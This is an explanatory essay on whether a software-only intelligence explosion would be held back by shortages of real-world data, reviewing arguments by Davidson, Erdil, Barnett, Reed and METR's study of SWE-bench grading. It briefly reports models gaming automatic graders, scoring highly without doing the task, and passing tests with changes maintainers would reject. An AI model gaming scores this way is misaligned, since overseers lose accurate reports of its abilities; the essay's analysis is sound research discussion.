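# Would a software-only intelligence explosion need data from the physical world and the economy?

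## What a software-only intelligence explosion is and where data enters it

A software-only intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period of accelerating AI progress in which AI systems improve AI software while the stock of computer chips stays roughly fixed. Better software makes the AI systems better at research, so they make further improvements sooner. The case without new chips gets separate attention because a chip factory takes years to build, whereas a company can use a better training method on the machines it already owns. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) that the first systems able to do all of AI research could lead to dramatically more advanced ones within months.

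They use "software" broadly, to cover the design of the neural network, the algorithm that trains it, the techniques for obtaining good training data, and the auxiliary programs that let a model use tools or work in several steps. In a newsletter piece for the research institute Epoch AI that gives his own views, Anson Ho explains that researchers usually measure software progress by how much less training compute (the number of calculations used in training) developers need to reach the same capability. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, though his 80% interval runs from twofold to fiftyfold, and he thinks better data plausibly explains much of the fall. The AI researchers would therefore have to improve data, and they might also run short of it.

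### The feedback loop

The loop begins when a company has an AI system that can do the whole job of an AI researcher, from thinking of a hypothesis to designing, coding, running and interpreting the experiment. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the company can use the same chips to run many copies at once. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips needed to train a leading model could run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The effective workforce might start out much smaller, because if a copy needs thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of a few thousand experts.

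The copies then do research. Some of their discoveries reduce the compute each AI system needs, so the same chips can run more researchers, and other discoveries make each researcher more capable. Either way, the company gets more research done per month, so the next discoveries arrive sooner unless they have become harder to make. They probably will have become harder, since researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

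Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how these two tendencies compete. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers, and after the next doubling they can run four. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers each further doubling requires.

| Case | Papers needed for the first three doublings | Months each doubling takes | Implied r |
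|---|---|---|---|
| Progress fizzles | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 | about 0.6 |
| Progress stays steady | 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Progress explodes | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | about 1.7 |

The last column gives r, the returns to software research, which is central to most quantitative work on the subject. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by 2^r, so if r is 2, efficiency quadruples. Equivalently, each doubling of efficiency requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).

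The threshold is 1 because the workforce also doubles with each doubling of efficiency. When r equals 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes the same amount of time. When r is above 1, the work grows by less than the workforce and each doubling takes less time, while below 1 the work grows by more and each doubling takes longer. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is 35% longer when r is 0.7 and 37% shorter when r is 3.

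Progress can still be fast at first when r is below 1. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, software would improve about thirtyfold in a bit under a year before the slowdown became severe. Whether r is above or below 1 determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but its pace also depends on its initial speed. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

The toy model leaves out several constraints. Research needs chips for experiments as well as for running the AI researchers, and training a new system can take months. Ho adds that some of the most valuable past algorithms help mainly in larger training runs, which a fixed stock of chips would rule out, and he leans against an explosion for that reason. These constraints all come from limited computing power, so they would remain even if data were unlimited.

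The model does not include data. Once the AI researchers in it have written enough papers, their successors become more efficient. Real AI systems, however, get their abilities by training on data.

### How models get their skills

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. People wrote most of this text for other purposes, as web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, with all the data published. Recent larger models use about five times as much. *GLM-5* (2026), a report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, describes a base model trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek,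 reports 33 trillion for the larger of its two models. Developers often follow this main run with a shorter one on carefully chosen material, which for Olmo 3 was 100 billion tokens intended to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge.

A pretrained model can continue a text, but it is not yet good at doing tasks on request. In the next step, called supervised fine-tuning, developers train it to imitate demonstrations, each of which pairs a task with a good way of doing it. Sometimes human experts write the demonstrations; OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for this purpose. Other AI systems can also write them, and Ettinger and colleagues used synthetic examples with long chains of written reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues then trained their model on pairs of better and worse answers, so that it learned to prefer the better one.

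The other main method is reinforcement learning with automatic scoring, in which the developer supplies a task and a way to check the result, but the model has to work out how to do the task. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at the start-ups that sell such tasks, describe the procedure. The model is placed in a constructed setting, called a reinforcement-learning environment, where it can take certain actions, such as running code or clicking buttons. A grader, usually a program, scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring strategies more likely. In one common type of task, the model gets a software project with a bug, and the grader runs the project's tests to check whether the bug is fixed. In another, the model has to build a summary table in an imitation of Excel, and the grader compares the table with a correct one.

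The first training tasks were in mathematics and programming, mostly because answers in those fields are easy to check. Office work in imitation business software is now a major area of growth. A single task typically costs between $200 and $2,000 to make. Its difficulty has to suit the model, because training can't distinguish good strategies from bad ones if the model always fails or always succeeds. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. They worried most about models finding ways to get a high score without doing the task.

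The later stages of training use far fewer tokens than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that *Olmo 3*'s smaller model had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining data and about 45 billion for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning combined, which is less than 1% of the total. But token counts are a poor guide to how hard data is to get. In reinforcement learning the model writes most of the text itself, and realistic tasks and trustworthy scores are scarce. A program can test a bug fix in seconds on the company's own machines. Nobody can score a new drug or a sales campaign that way, because the result comes from patients or customers and may take months or years to arrive. The time between an action and the result that shows whether it worked is called the feedback delay. In this debate, "real-world data" means records of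 actions with outcomes of this kind.

Developers also tend to build skills one field at a time. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent tasks and other areas, each on data for its own area and then by reinforcement learning, before training a single model to reproduce what the experts could do. This shows that one of the stronger developers still found it worthwhile to obtain data for each field, though it does not prove that skills learned in one field fail to help in another.

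### Three kinds of shortage and three phases

In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), Davidson distinguishes three kinds of data shortage, a division he credits to the researcher Herbie Bradley. Data quantity is the amount of material of a kind the developer already has, such as encyclopaedia articles. Data quality is how well the material demonstrates a skill it covers. An expert's step-by-step solution to a hard mathematical problem is better data than a student's muddled one, even if both reach the answer. Data coverage is whether the material shows a skill at all. A model may have been trained on thousands of finished financial spreadsheets but no record of somebody building one, and collecting more finished spreadsheets would not fill that gap.

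A shortage of any of these could occur at different times, and Davidson expects AI progress to pass through three phases. In the first, companies keep enlarging and improving their models much as they do now, until AI systems match people at AI research. He counts them as matching people when a company's AI systems, working alone, would make roughly as much progress as its human researchers would with no AI developed after 2020. The second phase is the software-only explosion, which happens inside the datacentre. AI systems get better at AI research very fast but may improve much more slowly at unrelated work. In the third phase, broad deployment, AI systems learn thousands of particular occupations from data about each.

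He accepts that a lack of data could delay the automation of AI research. Code is abundant, but there is much less material showing, for example, how a good researcher decides which experiment is worth running, and companies may have to record their own staff at work or build training exercises for most parts of the job. That affects when an explosion could start, but the dispute about real-world data is mainly over what happens afterwards.

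### Whether the loop stops, and whether its product is good at other work

People use "data bottleneck" to refer to two different claims. The first is that the loop would nearly stop because the AI researchers would run out of the data they need to make better AI researchers. The second is that the loop may run very well but still produce a system that is excellent at AI research and poor at managing a factory or treating patients, because its training didn't teach it those skills.

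One claim can be true without the other because AI research is unusual work, which an AI company does on its own machines, where it can see the results. Davidson points out that if its AI systems are weak at some part of the job, the company can study the failures directly and write tests and training exercises for that weakness. It doesn't have this access to a hospital or a shipping firm, where it depends on other people to let its systems in and share the results, and often has to wait for physical processes.

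The parameter r bears only on whether the loop accelerates. It measures how much software improves per unit of research effort, and it could be 2 even if the AI system could not run a warehouse. Evidence that r exceeds 1 therefore does not show that broad ability would follow. Likewise, the fact that AI cannot learn some things in a datacentre does not refute the loop unless AI research requires some of those things. Acceleration could still affect how soon AI gains broad ability, because a long run of software progress might produce a learning algorithm that needs far less data than today's. The same shortage of real-world data would then hold AI back for a much shorter time.

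Davidson thinks that data shortages would slow the loop but not stop it from accelerating, and that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within about a year of the explosion. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI would gain ability in other fields only after deployment, and he finds versions of this view in Bradley and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. Several current and former Epoch AI researchers likewise argue that broad capability needs data from physical experiments and from AI at work in the economy.

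## The argument from Epoch AI researchers that research needs data as well as thought

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's newsletter that AI systems could not speed up AI research for long by thought alone. They made the case together in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), and Erdil made it again in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (April 2025). A notice on the newsletter, including on Ho's piece about software progress, states that posts give their writers' views rather than Epoch's. Epoch now lists both men as former employees. Erdil later co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work.

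Erdil and Barnett concede, based on earlier estimates from several kinds of software, that a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers' effort. But they think research also needs data, and that neither can fully replace the other. An AI company that automated its research could multiply the effort by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) while its supply of data hardly grew. The shortage of data would then end the acceleration.

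### Two meanings of "data"

In the joint post, "data" mostly means the results of experiments that AI companies run on their own chips. To learn whether a new training method works, a researcher has to train models with it, and the outcome of each run is data. Erdil and Barnett write of using experimental compute to generate data, and they propose to remedy the shortage through the physical work of obtaining more chips. In his own post, Erdil lists both experimental compute and real-world data as bottlenecks. He thinks both would have to grow along with research effort, and that simulated researchers in a single datacentre could not make this happen.

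A company short of experimental results can buy more chips, but chips would not give it the records of a hospital or a warehouse. In the model of AI progress in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a lack of experimental compute slows research into better algorithms. A lack of data means that each new algorithm adds less ability, because data helps to turn algorithms into capable systems.

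Erdil argues for the first bottleneck at some length and says much less about the second. In his interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away* (2025), Erdil said that many human skills don't have very good training data. He also described a language model playing the video game *Pokémon Red*. The model could explain how to get through a certain cave, because the web is full of guides to the game, but it stayed stuck there for 48 hours. The example suggests that reading about a task does not teach a model to do it. It doesn't show that the missing practice has to come from the outside world, since a company can run a video game on its own machines as often as it likes.

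### How a fixed input limits the pace of research

Economists have a standard function for two inputs that can partly replace each other. If L is research effort, D is data and Y is the pace of research, then

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)D^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight on effort, and ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative and the scarcer input eventually limits output. Erdil and Barnett do not write out the function. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) uses it to reconstruct their argument, with a = 0.5.

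Suppose that L and D both start at 1, which makes Y equal to 1 as well. Now hold D fixed and let L grow without limit. Because ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the first term disappears, so Y approaches 0.5^(1/ρ) and can never exceed it. For the elasticity, Erdil and Barnett cite an estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who found a value of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That makes ρ about −0.43 and the ceiling about 5. However many researchers the company ran, research would never go more than five times as fast as at the start. (Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets a ceiling of about 6.)

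| Elasticity | ρ | Pace with 10 times the effort | With 100 times | With 1,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | −0.43 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | none |

The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. Increasing the elasticity from 0.7 to 0.83 raises the ceiling from 5 to 32, although the two rows differ little until effort has grown about a hundredfold. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a ceiling between about 2 and 100.

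Erdil and Barnett claim that an elasticity of 0.7 is enough to make an explosion stop before efficiency improves tenfold. Davidson says he is not sure where this figure comes from. A ceiling on the pace of research does not directly limit efficiency, because a laboratory working steadily at five times the old pace still keeps improving its software.

One can check the claim by combining the function with r, the returns to software research, now measured on effort and data together. If the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to software efficiency and D stays fixed, the growth rate of efficiency increases only while r × s is greater than 1, where s is the percentage by which the pace of research rises when effort rises by 1%. With equal weights, s starts at 0.5, so growth accelerates only if r is above 2, even if the elasticity is 1. When the elasticity is 0.7, s also falls as effort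 outgrows data. If r is 3, the growth rate peaks at only 14% above its starting level, once efficiency has risen about fivefold. If r is 4, it peaks after a thirteenfold gain. At this elasticity, Erdil and Barnett's claim that the acceleration ends before efficiency has improved tenfold holds for any r below about 3.7.

Improvement would still continue long after the peak. With r at 3, efficiency grows at about 80% of its initial rate after a hundredfold gain, and at 45% after a thousandfold gain. If automation multiplied research effort a thousandfold overnight, progress would suddenly become four or five times faster, once, and then gradually slow. This could change AI a great deal within a few years, though it would not be an explosion.

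### Whether AI research resembles manufacturing

Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and they offer the manufacturing figure as one example of how other industries behave. They conclude that an explosion is unlikely by default, but allow that AI research could be unusual and have an elasticity of 1 or more.

Davidson thinks manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research. Economists often estimate ρ in settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. Their estimates also describe the effect of hiring more workers, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. AI researchers can also test an idea on a small model before trying it on a large one, and a washing-machine factory has no equivalent. Studies that cover longer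 periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast AI researchers could invent such methods in days or weeks.

He thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, based partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited talent and today's chips. Nobody has tested those guesses. He gives better reasons for distrusting the manufacturing figure than for adopting any particular replacement.

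There is some evidence from AI itself. Erdil and Barnett point out that the compute used in AI experiments and the efficiency of AI software have both been growing about three- to fourfold a year, and that each has grown faster in AI than in other kinds of software. Tamay Besiroglu, who left Epoch with Erdil to found Mechanize, said in the interview with Patel that traditional software improved by roughly 30% a year, about as fast as its hardware, and that AI software sped up when AI hardware did. He added that new algorithms tend to come from laboratories with many chips, and that many of the important ones are ways of using chips better. Patel objected that two trends can rise together without one causing the other, and that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with much less compute. Erdil replied that when two inputs are complements, either can be the bottleneck, so a badly run laboratory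 can waste its chips.

Patel also cited a survey by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who had asked AI researchers how they would fare with a thirtieth of their compute. By Patel's account, they expected to make about a third of their usual progress. With an elasticity of 0.7 and equal weights, the production function gives only a tenth. Lowering the weight on D from 0.5 to about 0.18 makes the function match the researchers' answer at the same elasticity, but it also raises the ceiling from 5 to about 50. The low ceiling therefore depends as much on the assumption of equal weights as on the manufacturing estimate. Erdil doubts that we can learn much from such answers. A single researcher who lost most of their chips would still benefit from discoveries by better-equipped colleagues, and nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry loses most of its chips.

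Davidson also questions whether the second input would stay fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If those experiments are what research needs, D doubles along with L and there is no ceiling. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative, and that software progress does not allow more of them because the largest models grow too. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though the number of such experiments the world could run fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips.

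Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour in leading AI companies. In their baseline model the two replace each other easily, which would leave room for an explosion. When they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, their estimate fell to about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more compute. They had only rough data on research compute and wages, and Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), had already argued that the debate rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise.

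These disputes are about compute. In his 2026 essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson points out that a company can reuse the same training data in every experiment, so running more experiments takes more compute but no more data. Erdil and Ho both worry that the best algorithms help mainly in large training runs. Davidson accepts that this might halve r and "could very plausibly block" an explosion, but he counts it as a compute bottleneck too.

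The two sides therefore disagree less than their terms suggest. If the argument from the production function is correct, a lack of chips for experiments would prevent an explosion even at a company that owned records of every job in the economy, so the argument is not evidence that the research loop needs real-world data.

### Whether AI would master research before other work

In the second half of their joint post, Erdil and Barnett argue that research draws on such a wide range of abilities that an AI system able to do all of it could also do most other jobs. If so, AI would automate much of the ordinary workforce's work before it fully automated research, and AI companies would have collected data from a large part of the economy by then.

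Erdil and Barnett's main example is the medical scientist. They took 14 of the occupation's tasks from O*NET, an American survey of occupations, and guessed that six need only abstract reasoning, meaning language, logic and mathematics. These six included writing articles and applying for grants, but only one of them, standardising drug dosages and the procedures for making medicines, was among the five most important tasks. The other eight tasks included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and using electron microscopes. Erdil and Barnett then had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and they report that many of those tasks also required physical presence or complicated computer use.

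The count supports a point about science in general, although the labels are guesses and a task that is half reasoning counts as a failure. It is weak evidence about AI research, where nobody handles toxic materials and the experiments run on computers. Erdil argues more directly in his own post that real workplaces are messy and full of details that people forget when they picture research as writing code and reasoning about results. He therefore does not expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general.

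There are several reasons to think it could come earlier. As Davidson pointed out, an AI company has direct access to its own research. AI researchers are also expensive, so the company gains a lot by replacing them, and much of their work is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI could accelerate mainly on tasks whose results are easy to check, which include optimising algorithms, much of coding and many parts of mathematics. They point out that computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Their condition for accelerating software progress does not include broad ability.

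But ease of checking varies within AI research too. A program can quickly measure whether a change reduces the compute needed to run a model, while finding out whether a new network design is better may take a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues show that the gains are limited if AI helps with only one part of the work. If two processes each account for half the compute needed to train a model, reducing one to zero would only double overall efficiency, and progress would then depend on the other. They call such temporary accelerations growth spurts. Erdil's doubts are most convincing for the parts of the job that are slow to check, since an AI system would have few scored attempts to learn from.

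Erdil and Barnett also point out that software libraries, laboratory equipment and coding assistants have automated large parts of research without dramatically accelerating science, which suggests that the remaining tasks held progress back. More recent estimates by Cunningham and colleagues support their view of the present. They estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain per point since the launch of coding agents at 9%, but they also find signs that it has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

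### A general automation explosion

Erdil and Barnett expect AI to transform the economy by a different route, a "general automation explosion". They start from research's modest contribution to economic growth. American labour productivity rose by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth, to public and private research. Investment in machines and buildings accounted for around half. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They argue that if AI systems could do both research and other work, companies would earn far more by using most of them for non-research work.

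In this account, growing computing infrastructure gradually lets AI do more kinds of jobs, over years or perhaps decades. As AI takes over more work, output grows, which allows more investment in chips and everything needed to make them. Using AI at work also produces data. More compute and data make AI more capable, so it can take over more work. Erdil and Barnett think economic growth could eventually be ten times as fast as today, or faster. They expect large and visible waves of job losses well before that, whereas a software-only explosion could begin inside one company while most workplaces looked much as they do now.

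Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for such a loop to sustain itself. Suppose a 1% rise in AI capability raises economic output by x%, and raising training compute and data by 1% each raises capability by y%. If investment in compute and data keeps pace with output, growth accelerates when x × y exceeds 1, even without better algorithms. They expect loops that run through the wider economy to be slower than the software loop.

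This is why the possibility of explosive growth does not shorten Erdil's forecasts. In his view, such growth can begin only after AI has automated much of the economy, so it cannot cause that automation.

### Erdil's odds and later work at Epoch

Erdil still thinks a software-only explosion is possible. He gives about a 10% chance that, within the next decade, algorithmic progress in AI becomes ten times as fast for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute at most doubles. He describes his arguments as "not very strong", and he thinks the chance of an explosion would be about 50% if they failed. Together, these figures imply that he gives the arguments roughly a one in five chance of failing.

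In 2025, Davidson estimated a 10–40% chance of a different event, a gain of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in under a year without new hardware. At the three- to fourfold annual progress that Erdil and Barnett cite, three months at ten times the normal speed would improve software only about 16- to 32-fold. Davidson therefore gave a similar or higher probability to a much larger gain, although he did not say by when it would happen. He wrote that he found it hard to tell whether he and Epoch disagreed about the overall conclusion.

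Erdil has shortened his forecast of how long it will take for AI to be able to do any job that a person could do remotely. In November 2023 he expected it to take about 40 years. In a recorded conversation with Barnett about a year and a half later, he said 30 years, explaining that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he had predicted. His April 2025 post gives a median of about 20 years. These revisions did not reflect a change in his view about a software-only explosion.

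Other Epoch researchers have been more open to a software-only intelligence explosion than Erdil and Barnett, who had called one unlikely by default. In July 2026, Denain and Ho wrote in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that very rapid improvement after the automation of AI research is "actually quite plausible", or at least that the known bottlenecks do not clearly seem strong enough to prevent it. Neither Erdil nor Barnett wrote the later post, so it shows disagreement within Epoch rather than a retraction. It is also not clearly a reversal by Ho, who leans against an explosion in his piece on software progress but does not rule one out.

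Denain and Ho doubt the next step in the argument, where many forecasts assume that a large population of superhuman AI systems would develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. They say the time depends on how hard each technology is to build, which almost nobody has tried to work out. They propose choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI systems can do and what machinery they control, and then estimating how long development would take. This work can begin with AI systems as good as the best human experts, without knowing what a superintelligence would be like. If a billion such systems could build something within a few years, a billion cleverer ones could too, but a negative result for human-level systems would leave the question open for better ones.

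They know of only one public analysis of this kind. Damon Binder designed a simple solar power system that an economy with abundant robot labour could build, and calculated that its capacity could double within weeks. He assumes the robots are already capable, so his calculation doesn't address how AI would learn to operate them or how much physical practice that would take.

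## The argument that most skills can be learned only through deployment

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, thinks AI systems would have to learn most skills by doing the work in the world. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, he argues that skill needs practice, that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most jobs, and that neither more efficient learning nor simulation would make up for the missing data. He therefore doubts that a datacentre full of automated AI researchers, cut off from the economy, would find a cure for Alzheimer's disease or learn to run a Fortune 500 company. Erdil and Barnett's production-function argument is mostly about chips for experiments, whereas Reed is concerned with data that no quantity of chips would supply. He warns readers that his claims are bombastic and often flippant.

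### Practice and the record of the steps

Reed begins by noting that AI abilities are uneven. Language models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam while being nowhere near able to practise law, and they have consistently lost at noughts and crosses. He concludes that models become good at whatever they get the chance to practise, and that no single general ability improves all their skills at once. He also cites an account by Mechanize, Erdil's start-up, in which one engineer spends a week building a reinforcement-learning environment to correct one failure in a leading model. If every skill needs such work, automating AI research won't produce the other skills as a by-product.

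The week of engineering is weak evidence, because a company with millions of automated engineers would have plenty of engineering time. The company might still lack knowledge of the job the environment has to imitate. Reed admits that reinforcement learning may generalise better than Mechanize's account implies, although he thinks AI companies would have demonstrated this by now if it were true.

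For most jobs, he argues, the available text consists of descriptions, commentary and advice, and doesn't record the steps someone took to do the work. He compares this to training AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of chess games. A system trained to predict sentences like "White attacked too early" would learn to write convincing commentary. Game records show each position, each move and who won, so a system can learn from them which moves work. Programming is the main exception, because the code people have posted online is the work itself.

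Like Erdil's *Pokémon* example, the comparison is better evidence that practice matters than that the practice must happen in the real world. AlphaZero learned from games against itself and mastered chess in four hours of training, as Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* recounts. This worked because the rules of chess determine exactly what happens after each move, and few jobs have rules like that.

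Reed suggests imagining how good AI would be at programming if the internet had never existed. He guesses that matching today's progress would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks AI is in this position for most kinds of tasks. Twenty billion hours is a year of full-time work for ten million people. But he assumes today's talent and computing power, and so roughly today's way of learning. Before the internet, people learned to program from manuals, teachers and practice in far fewer hours. His estimate is so large partly because current models learn inefficiently.

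### Whether the relevant data is ever zero

A software-only explosion might produce models that learn from far less data. Reed doubts that AI companies have a strong record of achieving this, because he, like Ho, attributes much of the past progress to better data. His more basic answer is that the relevant data for most tasks of interest doesn't exist ("literally zero", as he puts it in a narration recorded in August 2026), so learning more efficiently from data wouldn't help.

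This leaves out what a system could learn from related tasks. Suppose that its skill at a task depends on

E × (D + wR)

where E is sample efficiency, D is the number of direct records of the task, R is the number of records of related tasks, and w is the value of a related record compared with a direct one. When D is zero, greater efficiency is useless only if w is zero too. With a million related records and w at 0.001, the related data is worth a thousand direct records. That is far too little for a system that needs 100,000, but enough for one that is a hundred times as efficient.

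For people, w is clearly above zero. A new president has never done the job and relies on experience from other offices. Nobody knows how large w would be for a much better AI system, so the claim that there is no relevant data depends on how far skills carry over.

Reed's own examples suggest that D is also often above zero. He is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort. Yet he also argues that data owners have more power than they realise, cites Ukraine as an owner using that power, and credits Europe with a rich stockpile of data from its science and industry. In these cases the data exists, but AI companies don't have it. Reed allows for this when he adds that companies may only lack data "in a form that companies can readily feed" to their models. A company could try to buy such records before deploying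 its AI widely, though its access might be slow and incomplete.

D really is zero for the results of actions that nobody has taken, such as giving patients a newly invented drug. Experience with other drugs may help researchers choose a good candidate, but only a trial will show whether it works.

### Goodhart's law and automatic graders

A company short of practice data could still make progress if it could measure what its models lacked. Reed thinks it often couldn't measure this, because of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a government funds schools according to exam results, teachers may drill exam technique, and marks then rise faster than knowledge. An isolated AI company would choose between new versions of a model by their test scores, and would tend to favour versions that exploit flaws in the tests. Its scores could keep rising while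 its models got little better at real work. Reed imagines a company trying to make its next model good enough at politics to become president. The company would have only its own test of political skill, but voters would decide the election.

His evidence comes from programming. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), a paper from METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, compares an automatic grader with human reviewers. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program's code, which the project's maintainers can accept ("merge") or send back. The grader is part of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. A model proposes a change to fix each problem, and the grader runs software tests on the change.

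METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, 265 of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They were not told whether a person or an AI had written each change. They would have accepted only about 68% of the human-written changes, so human review is noisy. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by that 68%, which turns a raw rate of 34% into 50%.

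On this adjusted scale, the acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been accepted. Some were poorly written, some broke other code, and some did not properly fix the original problem. The grader in this study was a set of ordinary software tests, although Reed calls the graders AI.

The gap alone shows that the tests were an incomplete measure. Goodhart's law also predicts that the gap will grow as developers aim at the score, but METR's evidence of this growth is much weaker. Adjusted acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that led the field on release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be chance. Reed writes that developers can raise benchmark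 scores without raising acceptance rates, and *Are LLMs not getting better?*, a blog post, concludes from METR's results that models had not improved at programming for over a year. METR claims only weak evidence of slower improvement, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

METR also warns against treating the gap as a fundamental limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt at each problem, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after getting comments. METR also thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults.

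Graders can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some tests in the original SWE-bench could reject correct fixes, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems and built the Verified version from those that passed. In METR's study, the maintainers found a wrongly rejected fix for only one of 27 problems among the AI changes that failed the tests. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* says that flaws in evaluations are easier to detect than they were a short time ago.

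METR exposed the gap with only four maintainers, without deploying the models across the software industry. Developers can also build the reviewers' standards into a new test. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), an article by a software vendor, reports that the AI company Cognition did this with criteria from senior maintainers, and that the best model scored 13.4% on the hardest problems when the benchmark came out in June 2026. This approach works for jobs in which an expert can recognise good work by looking at it, but much less well for an election strategy, because experienced campaigners may disagree about it until the votes are counted.

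### What customers, voters and opponents reveal

Reed has another reason to distrust simulation, which he calls more fundamental but also more speculative. He associates it with the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows what the neighbours buy, and an engineer knows which machine is about to fail. No central planner could gather all this, partly because people often don't know what they would choose until they face the choice. Prices and purchases reveal some of this knowledge. Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier, and says he isn't sure he understands it well.

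Reed applies this argument to an AI system that tries to simulate a market. He suspects that even an arbitrarily intelligent system would lack data on how customers respond to a new product, because that data does not exist until somebody offers the product for sale. He has had a similar experience with *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about 12 hours to play. He spends weeks preparing a strategy, and the other players make it useless within five minutes. He expects a superintelligence newly deployed from the datacentre to do about as badly.

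This is a good argument against perfect prediction, but competent work seldom requires perfect prediction. Human managers don't know how customers will respond either, so they use what they learned about prices, advertising and fashion from earlier products. An AI manager would have to make better guesses than its competitors and correct them quickly. The players at Reed's table can't predict their opponents either, and one of them still wins. Hayek's point implies that AI systems would still need market feedback, as human firms do, and that some of it would take a season or a year to arrive, but it does not show that the systems would start out incompetent.

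### Whether deployment has to come first

Like Reed, Davidson expects AI to learn particular occupations during a phase of broad deployment, but they disagree about what can happen before that phase. A model that needs practice at managing factories could get it after a software-only explosion. Unless AI research itself needs outside data, the need for practice would slow only what comes after the explosion. It would not slow even that if the automated researchers could first invent a much faster learner.

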